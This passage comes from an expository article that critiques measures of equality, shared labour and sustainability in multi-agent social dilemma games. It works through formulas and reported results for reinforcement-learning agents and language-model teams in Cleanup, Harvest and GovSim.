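A simpler repair is to replace the total in the formula with the sum of the absolute returns, so that −50 counts as 50. The gap between two returns is never larger than the sum of their absolute values, so this version also stays between 0 and 1. It is defined even when the returns sum to zero, unless every return is zero.

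Some papers add a small constant to the denominator, as Oin and colleagues do. In their model resources can't fall below zero, so the constant only prevents division by zero when everybody has nothing. The Gini coefficient is then 0 and E is 1, the highest possible score. In a game with fines, returns can sum to zero without all being zero, and the constant doesn't prevent extreme values of E. For returns of 30, 0 and −30, adding 0.000001 to the total gives an E of about −40 million.

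The table gives the score for returns of 60, 10 and −50 under each method.

| Method | E |
|---|---|
| 2017 formula | −2.67 |
| 2017 formula with a small constant added to the total | about −2.67 |
| Negative returns counted as zero | 0.43 |
| Absolute returns in the denominator | 0.39 |
| Modified Gini index | 0.03 |

The last three methods all give scores between 0 and 1, but for this group the scores range from moderate to extreme inequality. Counting negative returns as zero ignores how far into debt an agent has gone. Putting absolute returns in the denominator offsets part of the gap, because a larger debt also makes the denominator larger. The modified index still compares the gaps with a small total, so it gives almost the lowest score possible. In games with fines, it would help to publish the individual returns, or at least how many were negative.

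### One episode or many

Suppose two agents take turns winning over many episodes. In odd episodes the first gets 10 and the second gets 0, and in even episodes the returns are reversed. E is 0.5 in every episode, the lowest possible score for two agents, but E calculated from their average returns of 5 each is 1.

The 2017 paper does not specify whether to calculate E for each episode and average the scores, or to average each agent's returns over episodes and calculate E once. Its formulas for collective return, sustainability and peace all include a symbol for averaging over episodes, but its formula for equality does not. Since a return covers one episode, the natural reading is to calculate E for each episode and then average.

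If the group's total return is the same in every episode, averaging each agent's returns across episodes before computing equality never gives a lower score than computing equality for each episode and averaging the results. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out when returns are averaged, so the gap between two agents' average returns is at most the average of their per-episode gaps. Two papers could therefore report quite different equality for identical behaviour.

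The difference is especially large in self-play. If copies of one program start each episode in random places, they all have the same expected return, unless the program treats agents differently according to their number. Over enough episodes their average returns will converge, and E calculated from those averages will approach 1 even if one lucky copy takes nearly everything in each episode.

Whether to measure equality per episode or over the long run depends on what an episode represents. The agents in these games can't save apples for the next episode, so a good episode does not make up for a bad one, which favours scoring each episode separately. The long-run figure shows whether the same agent always comes out ahead, so reporting both would show whether inequality came from luck within an episode or from a lasting advantage.

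Perolat and colleagues tested whether early advantages last. They trained twelve agents on maps divided into regions, picked the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes, and tracked its returns through the rest of training. On a map where walls left a single entrance to each region, this agent's advantage eventually faded. On a similar map where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, early success brought no lasting benefit. An equality score from one early episode could not have shown whether an advantage would last.

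### Other measures of equality

The Jain index is common in network engineering, where it measures whether users get fair shares of a system. Danassis and colleagues report it alongside the Gini coefficient:

J = (sum of returns)² / (N × sum of squared returns)

For returns of 50, 30 and 20, J is 10,000 / (3 × 3,800), or about 0.88. If k of the N agents share everything equally, J is k/N, the same as E. The lowest value is therefore 1/N when no return is negative, although Danassis and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. J can be 0 only if positive and negative returns cancel out.

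The Jain index J equals 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The two measures therefore always rank groups with positive totals in the same order, from most to least equal. Because the formula squares CV, small inequalities barely change the index. Two agents with returns of 55 and 45 have a Jain index of 0.99 but an E of 0.95. In one of the fishery settings, four agents had a Jain index of 0.971, which looks almost perfectly equal, but the standard deviation was about 17% of the mean.

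The Jain index stays between 0 and 1 even when returns are negative. For example, it is 0.02 for returns of 60, 10 and −50. But squaring removes the sign, so the index is 1 for three agents who each have a return of −10, and a group with returns of 10, −10 and −30 has the same index as one with −10, 10 and 30.

Unlike the Gini coefficient, variance stays the same when a constant is added to every return, and it can be used when returns are negative. But doubling every return quadruples the variance, so it can't be used to compare games with different reward scales.

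The maximin criterion ranks outcomes by the return of the worst-off agent. This return is the only measure in the next table that depends directly on how much an agent earned. It distinguishes a group in which everyone earns little from one in which everyone earns a lot, but it does not reflect the other agents' returns. The table compares it with the other measures for five groups of four agents.

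| Returns | E | Jain index | Variance | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 35, 35, 15, 15 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 100 | 15 |
| 43, 19, 19, 19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 108 | 19 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1,728 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

E and the Jain index rank the groups 35, 35, 15, 15 and 43, 19, 19, 19 differently. The second group is slightly more equal by E, and its poorest members have higher returns, but it is slightly less equal by the Jain index because squaring gives more weight to one return far from the average. The two measures can rank groups differently whenever the scores are close, so a small gain on only one of them is weak evidence that equality improved.

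Some papers on turn-taking use a simpler ratio, the lowest return divided by the highest. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) criticises this ratio for ignoring everyone in between. If the ratio includes all agents, it falls to zero when any agent gets nothing. Researchers therefore often leave out agents with nothing, but then those agents cannot lower the score. If two of ten agents split everything equally, the ratio among agents with rewards is 1, while E is 0.2. The ratio is undefined if nobody gets anything.

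### Taking turns

Two groups can have equal returns over many episodes but very different waits between rewards. The same researchers study this in the Honey-Jar Game, where agents compete for a single prize in each short episode. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets 100. If several agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if every agent in the group does, nobody gets anything. The group earns the most when exactly one agent takes the prize each time, and the agents can equalize their returns by taking turns.

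Suppose that two agents, A and B, win eight episodes in one of these orders:

- ABABABAB
- ABBAABBA
- AAAABBBB

Each agent wins four times, so E calculated on their total returns is 1 in every case. In AAAABBBB, however, B waits four episodes for its first win.

*The Coordination Gap* takes perfect alternation as its standard, in which every agent wins exactly once in any N consecutive episodes. It scores each run of N consecutive episodes and averages the scores. Its main measure, CALT, divides the number of different agents that reached the prize by the total number of arrivals, squares the result, and then reduces it if agents arrived together.

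For example, suppose there are three agents, and B wins, then C wins, and then A and B tie. Three different agents made four arrivals, so the first factor is (3/4)², or 0.5625. The numbers of agents that stayed away were 2, 2 and 1, a total of 5 out of the 6 expected without ties. The score is 0.5625 × 5/6, or about 0.47. By the same method, ABABABAB scores 1, ABBAABBA scores 0.68 and AAAABBBB scores 0.36.

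Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a measure called Rotational Periodicity, which cut calculation time by a factor of 6 to 20. One half compares each agent's number of wins with its fair share. The other half, which is meant to measure rhythm, compares an agent's average wait with the ideal of N − 1 episodes.

The rhythm half has a serious flaw. An agent's waits add up to the number of episodes it did not win, so their average depends on how often the agent won and hardly at all on when. Under the paper's definition, AAAABBBB gets a perfect score of 1, while ABBAABBA gets only 0.89. Even that difference comes from who won the first and last episodes, and it would disappear over a long run. In the paper's experiments, the measure ranked groups in nearly the same order as CALT and similar measures, but many agents stopped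 winning alone altogether, which a simple count of wins can detect. CALT is the safer choice for measuring turn-taking itself.

The experiments show how much equality measures can miss. The agents learned independently with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of how valuable each action has been. The paper defines reward fairness as the average return divided by the highest. E can't be lower than this ratio. For a given total and highest return, returns are most unequal when some agents get the highest return and the rest get nothing, and in that case E equals the ratio.

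With eight agents, the learners had a reward fairness of 0.993, against 0.893 for agents that moved at random. Their CALT score was only 0.025, against 0.147 for the random agents. The learners' rewards were therefore nearly equal, even though they took turns much less than the random agents did. The paper's reward fairness for two agents is 0.49, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.5, so the published figures may come from a slightly different calculation. Agents trained with better learning algorithms might take turns more, but a high fairness score would still not show whether they did.

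CALT needs a single prize per episode and a record of who reached it, so it does not transfer easily to Harvest or Cleanup, where several agents can eat apples at the same step. Turn-taking can still matter in such dilemmas. In the fishery experiments, Danassis and colleagues describe a run in which four agents used the repeating signal to take turns, with two fishing at its first and third values and the other two at its second and fourth. Without the signal, a sustainable group of four fished at every step, each at about 40% of maximum effort. The average Jain index for that setting was 0.979 with the signal and 0.971 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Because the agents' shares were about equally even in both cases, detecting the turn-taking requires a record of who fished when.

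## Shared labour and unequal agents: what equal returns do not show

A return measures how much reward an agent received, not what the agent did for the group. In Cleanup the two can differ completely, because agents are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning the river. Suppose that four agents finish an episode with 100 apples each and a fifth finishes with 20. E is 0.85 whether the fifth agent did all the cleaning or none of it. Equal returns do not show who did the cleaning either. If five agents finish with 100 apples each, they may have shared the cleaning, or one of them may have cleaned for half the episode and then collected apples twice as fast as the others.

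### Counting the cleaning

For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues added a measure of total contribution to the public good, which is the number of waste cells the group cleans. The total is 100 whether one agent cleans 100 cells or five agents clean 20 each.

The total number of cells cleaned is also a poor measure of how clean the river was. Under the 2018 rules, a new waste cell appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40% of the river. To hold the waste at any steady level below that, a group has to clean about one cell every two steps, whether the level is 5% or 35%. Apples grow much faster for a group that holds waste at 5% than for one that holds it at 35%, but the groups' totals differ only by the extra cells that the cleaner group removed at the start.

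Papers also count different things as contribution. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) scores an action 1 if it removes waste and 0 otherwise, and trains some agents to match another agent's scores. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* counts every step on which an agent uses its cleaning beam, whether or not it removes waste. If an agent fires ten times, hits waste five times and clears twelve cells, its contribution is 10, 5 or 12, depending on whether a paper counts beam uses, successful uses or cells cleared. The number of cells cleared measures what the agent achieved, while the number of beam uses is closer to a measure of effort. The difference matters when agents vary in skill or equipment.

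In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples alone, so none of these counts transfers. A researcher would instead have to count the apples that an agent could have taken but did not.

### How evenly the work is spread

The altruism and fairness study measures the spread of labour with the formula it uses for equality of returns, putting each agent's number of beam uses, L, in place of its return:

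M = 1 − (sum of |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2(N − 1) × sum of all labour)

M is 1 when everyone works equally and 0 when one agent does everything. Using N − 1 in place of N normalises the Gini coefficient, and the study does the same for returns, which is how two agents could have an equality score of 0.06. With two agents, the normalised score is twice the smaller share, so 0.06 means that the poorer agent received about 3% of the reward. The 2017 formula would have given 0.53.

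Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cells the team cleared. If two of five agents each clean half, the sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the effective number, its reciprocal, is 2. If all five clean a fifth each, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number is 5. The effective number equals the number of agents multiplied by the Jain index of their labour.

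The table compares the two measures for five agents that clean 100 cells in total.

| Cells cleaned by each agent | M | Effective number of cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 | 5 |

The effective number is easier to interpret because it is a number of agents. Like the Jain index, it squares the shares, so it separates the third and fourth rows, which M scores the same. Both measures are undefined if nobody cleans, and neither depends on how much work the team did, so the total should be reported with them.

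### Two agents and an unreliable beam

The altruism and fairness study trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, with ten random seeds per method and a cleaning beam that failed half the time. The paper appeared in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference notice and its baselines date from that period.

Its own method gives each agent a blend of its own expected future reward and its partner's, reduced when the two differ. Both the weights and the size of the reduction are adjustable. In Cleanup, the weights are 0.3 for the agent's own reward and 0.7 for its partner's. With the settings used there, an agent values an expected 80 for itself and 20 for its partner at about 32, and an expected 50 each at 50.

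| Agents trained on | Return per step | Equality of returns | Cleaning actions per step | M | Return per cleaning action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Altruism and fairness blend | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

Pairs trained on average reward used the cleaning beam 280 times per episode, and pairs trained on the blend used it 300 times. The two groups would score almost the same on total contribution, yet the blend pairs earned over 70% more. The paper stresses that one agent did all the cleaning in every average-reward pair, while both agents cleaned in nine of the ten blend pairs. It counts an agent as a cleaner if it uses the beam at least 50 times in an average episode. A lone cleaner with an unreliable beam may have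 been unable to keep up with the waste. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten blend pairs, so sharing the work may matter less when the work is easy.

The inequity-averse pairs show that agents can share returns more equally than work. The poorer agent received about 30% of the reward on average, but the agent that cleaned less did only about 11% of the cleaning. The paper attributes this to free riders leaving some apples for the cleaner without cleaning more themselves. The averages also combine different outcomes. Both agents cleaned in two of the ten pairs, only one agent cleaned in seven, and neither reached the threshold in the last. M had a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.36, which is consistent with a few pairs sharing the work well and many not sharing it at all.

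When the two settings were varied separately, more weight on the partner's reward increased cleaning and, up to a point, spread it more evenly. A stronger dislike of unequal rewards barely changed the amount of cleaning but made both work and rewards more equal. When agents put almost no weight on their own reward, equality and M both fell sharply. The way the agents blend rewards may explain this drop. Even at the Cleanup settings, an agent that expects 20 for itself and 80 for its partner values this at about 55, more than an even split, so a sufficiently altruistic agent is content to do the work and let its partner eat.

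### Eight language models at the river

Guo and colleagues tested eight models in OpenCleanup, their variant of Cleanup. Three were closed (GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5) and five were open (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.3-Flash). Each team of five copies of one model played three episodes of five trials, with up to 400 steps per trial. The map and hidden rules stayed fixed within an episode. Agents carried short written notes between trials, but they couldn't talk to each other and saw only their own scores.

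For nearly every model, the effective number of cleaners fell from trial to trial. This could be an efficient division of labour, in which some agents specialise in cleaning, or it could be free-riding. To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues compared each team's total cleaning and returns in the second and fifth trials. They left out the first, when agents were still learning how to make cleaning tools.

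- Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held or rose, which fits specialisation.
- GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which fits free-riding.
- GLM-5.3-Flash cleaned slightly less, as Claude did, but its returns fell.
- Qwen3.5-4B cleaned more over time, probably because it was slow to learn the tools.

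The notes support the free-riding interpretation. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing, while a teammate ate 39 apples without firing once. The teammate wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

The payoffs pushed the teams toward relying on one or two overworked cleaners. Guo and colleagues varied how many GPT-6-Luna agents were told to care about the group and how many to care only about themselves. A self-interested agent among four cooperators earned more than it would have by cooperating. But a lone cooperator among self-interested agents earned more than anyone did when nobody cooperated, because few apples grew without a cooperator. Each agent is therefore better off if somebody else cleans, but is better off cleaning than letting the apples stop growing.

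In this game, waste comes in three shades, and agents must lighten a dark cell twice before anyone can clear it. The effective number counts only cleared cells, so an agent that spends the whole trial lightening waste for others to clear gets no credit. Some Claude agents divided the work this way, and one wrote that its role was to sweep up the cells the others had lightened. The effective number may therefore understate how many agents took part in the best-organised teams. It also leaves out time spent making tools. Qwen3.5-4B spent about ten steps making tools for every cell it cleared or lightened, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-6-Sol.

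Guo and colleagues also plotted each model's mean return against the Gini coefficient of its agents' returns. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions. In OpenCleanup, GPT-6-Sol shared its apples just as evenly but had a far lower return. The teams with the lowest returns were the most unequal, though the Gini coefficient is unreliable when agents eat few apples. In the Harvest variant, the other seven models clustered near a simple scripted policy that eats apples as soon as it can. Guo and colleagues conclude that efficiency did not reduce fairness, but the plot compares different models over three episodes each, so it does not show what would happen if a team shared its apples more evenly. The Gini coefficient here also leaves out how evenly the agents shared the work.

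In the mixed team, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. Claude's return fell and its teammates' returns rose. The team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, so it looks successful by collective return.

Agents can also be trained to respond to labour directly. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* found that groups of five people did well in Clean Up when they could tell each other apart and follow who had cleaned, and failed when they were anonymous. Its artificial agents reproduced this difference. Their extra reward compares contributions, rather than returns as inequity aversion does, and mainly penalises an agent for contributing less than its peers. Members of both the human and the artificial groups took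 turns cleaning. The OpenCleanup agents could also tell each other apart, by letter, but their cleaning still became more concentrated, so being identifiable is probably not enough when nothing depends on an agent's reputation.

### When agents are not alike

So far, every agent in a team has had the same abilities and valued apples equally. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) changes both conditions in two games, Harvest with ten agents and Coins with two. In Coins, an agent gains 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

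| Asymmetry | Harvest | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| In reward | An apple is worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five | A coin is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to the other, and a theft costs them 1 and 3 |
| In ability | Five agents have a wider beam for removing rivals | After one agent steals a coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps |

Suppose that each of the ten Harvest agents eats 100 apples. The five low-reward agents get 0.5 per apple and finish with 50, while the other five get 1.5 per apple and finish with 150, so E is 0.75 although all ten ate the same number. To equalise returns with the same 1,000 apples, the low-reward agents would have to eat 150 each and the others 50. Everyone would then have a return of 75 and E would be 1, but collective return would fall from 1,000 to 750.

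A training reward that pushes for equal returns has the same problem, and its effects on behaviour are worse. Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion and a related method called social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of its own recent reward to the others' average moves away from a target (here, equality). If every agent eats one apple every nine steps under their inequity aversion settings for Harvest, where the envy weight is 3, the decaying running totals average about 0.5 for the low-reward agents and 1.5 for the others. Each low-reward agent is about 1 behind five of its nine rivals, so it loses roughly 1.7 (3 × 5/9) at every step. Over nine steps it loses 15 and gains 0.5 from its apple, although no agent has misbehaved. It can shrink the gap by defecting, that is, by removing high-reward agents from play.

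In Harvest, low-reward agents trained with inequity aversion stopped moving altogether, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. With social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were aiming at the high-reward ones. In the version with wider beams, inequity aversion raised returns above those of ordinary learners but widened the gap between the two types.

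### Judging agents against their own range

The main part of the proposed three-part correction rescales each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached, so that 0 is its worst and 1 its best. The paper illustrates the idea with two prisoners. One faces 0 to 3 years depending on what both do. The other has a previous conviction, which adds 5 years to his sentence in every case. If the second prisoner betrays a loyal partner, he gets 5 years and the partner gets 3. The raw sentences make the betrayer look like the victim, but after rescaling he scores 1 and the partner 0.

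The second part multiplies the envy and guilt penalties by a weight for each type of agent, so that an agent with more influence on the game has a stronger reason to behave well. The third lets each agent see the running totals of the agents in its view and estimate the rest, with a delay, from those agents' last estimates.

In ten training runs per method, the corrected versions did better for both types of agent:

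- In Coins with unequal rewards, ordinary learners took coins of either colour and their average return fell to about zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, less so for the high-reward agent. With the correction, both agents learned to take only their own coins.
- In Coins with unequal ability, the agent whose thefts changed the coin colours earned less than its rival when both were selfish, because the rival then took the coins that its thefts had produced. The corrected methods reached cooperation faster than the originals.
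- In Harvest with unequal rewards, low-reward agents started to harvest again, and the gap in time spent out of play disappeared.
- In Harvest with wider beams, the two types ended with similar returns and fired at each other less.

These results support the diagnosis more firmly than the remedy. The experiments compare the original methods with versions that contain all three changes, so they do not show which change helped. Demir and colleagues also set the weights for each type of agent in advance, and in Coins the weights do not follow the stated principle. For inequity aversion, the ordinary agent has a weight of 13.5 and the agent that can change the coin colours has a weight of 8.

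Rescaling can also hide real deprivation. If rivals always drive an agent off, its running total may never pass 0.2. Whenever it reaches 0.2, its rescaled score is 1, the same as that of a rival at a personal best of 2, and the method then measures no unfairness between them. Demir and colleagues show that the ranges settle quickly during training, but a range can settle at a low level because the agent never had a chance to earn more.

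They report returns and the other measures separately for each type of agent, but do not report E. This is sensible whenever agents differ, because a single equality score mixes the inequality the designer built in with the inequality the agents created.

### Three standards of fairness

If two agents in Cleanup collect 100 apples between them, and one cleaned 80 cells and the other 20, equality requires 50 apples each, while proportionality to contribution requires 80 and 20. Equal opportunity is compatible with either split, and even with 95 and 5, if each agent would have earned the same as the other by behaving the same way.

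| Standard | Satisfied when | What a researcher must record |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | All returns are the same | Returns |
| Proportionality | Each agent's share of the reward matches its share of the work | Returns and labour for each agent |
| Equal opportunity | The same behaviour earns the same return in any agent's place | Returns when agents swap places |

The best argument for equality is that nobody can reliably say what each agent contributed. The three ways of counting cleaning disagree. In Cleanup, apples also need both cleaners to grow and harvesters to collect them, so crediting the apples to the cleaners alone is arbitrary. Agents also did not choose their abilities. If the designer gives one agent a beam that clears twice as many cells, a reward per cell cleared would favour that agent because of the designer's choice rather than anything it did.

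Returns proportional to work discourage free-riding better than equal returns do, because a group that gives idlers as much as workers gives every worker a reason to stop. The OpenCleanup teams drifted in this direction, as agents that had eaten well without cleaning decided to rely on others again. Counting time spent cleaning instead of cells cleaned would meet the objection about unequal beams, but it would also reward an agent for firing at clean water. In standard Cleanup, though, better cleaning alone can't make returns proportional to work, because cleaning earns no reward. The harvesters would have to leave apples for the cleaners, or the game would need to let agents transfer rewards to each other.

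Under equal opportunity, agents are responsible for what they choose but not for where they start. If one agent prefers to stand still, its low return does not count against the group. Researchers can test for equal opportunity by putting the same policy in every position and comparing returns. Identical agents that start in random places always pass this test. Agents with different reward functions fail it however they behave, since an agent that gets 0.5 per apple can't match one that gets 1.5 by doing the same thing.

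The correction that Demir and colleagues propose fits none of these standards exactly. It compares agents by how well each does relative to its own range, so it treats returns of 50 and 150 as equal if both agents are at their best. They defend it by comparison with progressive taxation, in which people who earn more pay a larger share. The weights resemble such a tax because they place a greater burden on the advantaged agents, but the rescaling does not. A progressive tax narrows the gap between rich and poor, while rescaling removes the gap from the comparison and leaves the high-reward agents with everything they had. That is reasonable for detecting defection, which is how the paper uses it. Using it as an account of fair shares would require an argument that an agent deserves the range it happened to get.

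## Sustainability: when rewards arrive and whether the resource lasts

A group can share its apples and its work evenly and still strip the orchard halfway through the episode. Perolat and colleagues introduced a measure called sustainability, written S, to detect this. It is the average time at which rewards arrive:

S = E[(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N]

Here tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i receives a positive reward, and E is again the average over episodes. An agent that eats apples at steps 100, 200 and 600 has a tᵢ of 300.

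If all the agents eat at a steady rate from the start, S is about half the step at which the apples run out. S is about 100 if the apples run out at step 200, and about 500 if the agents keep eating for 1,000 steps. In the 2017 commons game, S was already falling while the group's total return was still high, so the fall in S was an earlier sign of the collapse.

### Where the formula misleads

Suppose a group stands idle until step 900 and then strips the field. Its S is about 950, nearly twice the score of the steady harvesters. In Harvest, apples regrow only on empty spots, so a full map produces nothing. The group therefore wastes 900 steps of regrowth and then leaves the map bare.

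Agents trained with the 2017 discount factor are unlikely to learn to delay harvesting until late in an episode, since an apple 900 steps away is worth about 0.0001 of an apple now. Shorter delays are more plausible, and they also raise the sustainability score. A weak learner that is slow to find apples leaves them standing and can score higher than a competent one. In Cleanup, nothing grows until somebody cleans, so a group that ignores the river for 400 steps and then harvests steadily scores about 700, while a group that cleans straight away scores only a little over 500.

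S also does not measure how evenly rewards arrive over time, although steady harvesting is the usual example of good behaviour. A group that harvests steadily and a group that eats half its apples in the first 100 steps and half in the last 100 both score 500. The standard deviation of the eating times would distinguish the groups. It is about 289 steps for the steady harvesters, 451 for the group that eats at both ends, and 29 for the group that waits until step 900.

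An agent that collects nothing has no average collection time, and the 2017 formula has no rule for this case. When four agents have averages of 500 and a fifth collects nothing, S is 500 if the researcher leaves out the fifth agent and 400 if its time counts as zero. Using zero lowers the score when an agent collects nothing, but it has no other justification.

Every agent also counts equally, however little it collected. Suppose that four agents eat 300 apples each at a steady rate, and the fifth eats a single apple. S is 402 if the fifth agent eats its apple at step 10 and 598 if it does so at step 990, so the timing of one apple out of 1,201 can change the score by almost 200 steps. The size of a reward makes no difference either, as long as it is positive. If an agent eats an apple on the same step as it receives a 50-point fine, its reward for that step is −49, and the apple does not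 count toward S.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* avoids some of these problems with a variant that averages the proportion of the episode that had passed when each apple was collected, so steady harvesting scores 0.5. Because every apple counts equally, the fifth agent's single apple would barely change the score. Dividing by episode length also lets researchers compare games of 1,000 and 2,000 steps. But the group that waits until step 900 still gets 0.95.

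In Gathering, agents cannot exhaust the apples, so S reflects only when they collect them. Agents that eat throughout the episode will score close to 500 whether they leave apples for one another or take every one they can reach. A score far from 500 would mean that agents found the apples late or spent part of the episode out of play.

### Measuring the stock

Alternatively, a researcher can measure the resource itself by recording how much of it remains, when it collapses, or how often agents take more than regrowth can replace.

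*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses the first of these and also tests whether rewards arrive evenly over time. It plots the group's cumulative reward over one episode of Harvest. For agents trained on its blend of altruism and fairness, the plot is almost a straight line, so rewards arrived at a nearly constant rate. The selfish and inequity-averse groups had hardly any apples left on the map at the end.

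The stock at the last step is a weak test of sustainability on its own. The map resets after the episode, so apples left at step 1,000 earn no reward, and a group that maximised its total return would harvest the remaining apples in the final steps. The average stock over the whole episode would be less sensitive to this final harvest.

A measure of total stock can also miss local losses. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest described in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), apples grow in separate patches, so some patches can die while plenty of apples remain in others. A group can harvest indefinitely if it never eats the last apple in a patch, which the paper calls "endangered", so the number of patches still alive would be a better guide to future harvests than the number of apples. The 2019 reciprocity study also measures sustainability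 locally, but for single actions. It approximates the sustainability of taking an apple by the number of other apples within two squares, up to a maximum of three.

A resource that regrows as one pool has a natural reference level, the stock at which it grows fastest. Under the logistic rule common in fisheries economics, that level is half of capacity, and growth is slow when the stock is nearly empty or nearly full. Below half, each withdrawal also reduces the next round's growth. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) measures a "reserve gap", which is how far and for how long a shared energy reserve stays below the level of fastest growth. This measure reveals damage long before the reserve is empty.

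### GovSim's rules and measures

Researchers who test language models mostly take their measures of the resource from GovSim. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this simulation to study whether groups of language models can manage a commons. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A game lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

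The measures depend on the sustainable limit, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. Since the fish double, the limit is half the current stock. For a full lake it is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses this limit to argue that a resource game of this type is formally a sequential social dilemma. It treats policies that harvest at the limit as cooperative and those that harvest above it as defecting, and checks the payoff conditions from the 2017 definition.

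Piatti and colleagues keep the equality formula from 2017 and replace S with several measures:

- Survival time is the last month in which the stock is above 5 tons.
- Survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months.
- Efficiency is the total catch divided by 600 tons, which is 12 months at 50 tons, with a ceiling of 100%.
- Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit.

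The table applies these measures and S to five invented groups. In each group, all five agents catch the same amount. Over-usage here compares each catch with an equal share of the limit.

| Group's catch | Total (tons) | S (months) | Survival time | Efficiency | Over-usage | Stock left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 every month | 600 | 6.5 | 12 | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 100 in month 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 100% | 0 |
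| Nothing until month 12, then 100 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 17% | 8% | 0 |
| 10 every month | 120 | 6.5 | 12 | 20% | 0% | 90 |
| 80 in month 1, then 20 every month | 300 | 6.5 | 12 | 50% | 8% | 20 |

Survival time is the same for the best group, the group that waits, the group that hardly fishes and the group that overfished at the start. Efficiency separates the best group from the other three, but it is the same for the group that destroyed the lake in month 1 and the group that left it alone for 11 months. In the last row, the group overfishes in a single month and catches half of what it could have, although over-usage is only 8%. After the first catch the lake never holds more than 40 tons, because the agents then harvest exactly at the limit and the stock cannot recover.

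The efficiency formula also understates the maximum catch. A group that takes 50 tons a month for 11 months and then empties the lake catches 650 tons, which is 50 more than the formula's ceiling. The ceiling is sensible for a measure of good management, since emptying the lake does no harm to later catches only because the game ends.

Over-usage is the least reliable of these measures, because the printed formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five agents each take 20 tons, they destroy a full lake, but the formula gives 0% because no one took more than the group limit of 50. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% for this outcome, which suggests that its code compared each catch with a per-agent limit. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives the per-agent formula. That version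 can still count harmless catches as over-usage, as the second row below shows.

| Catches from a full lake | Total | Over-usage, group limit (50) | Over-usage, equal share (10) | Does the stock shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 2 | 50 | 0% | 80% | No |
| 60, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 20% | 20% | Yes |

Comparing the group's total catch with the group's limit gives the right answer in all three rows. The per-agent version is useful for finding out who took more than an equal share.

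### Results for language models

Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times in each of the three scenarios. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, 53.3%, or 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, so only one run separates each of the top three models from the next. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month, before they could talk. GPT-4-turbo was almost as efficient as GPT-4o (52% against 55%), although its resource lasted 6.6 months on average against 9.3.

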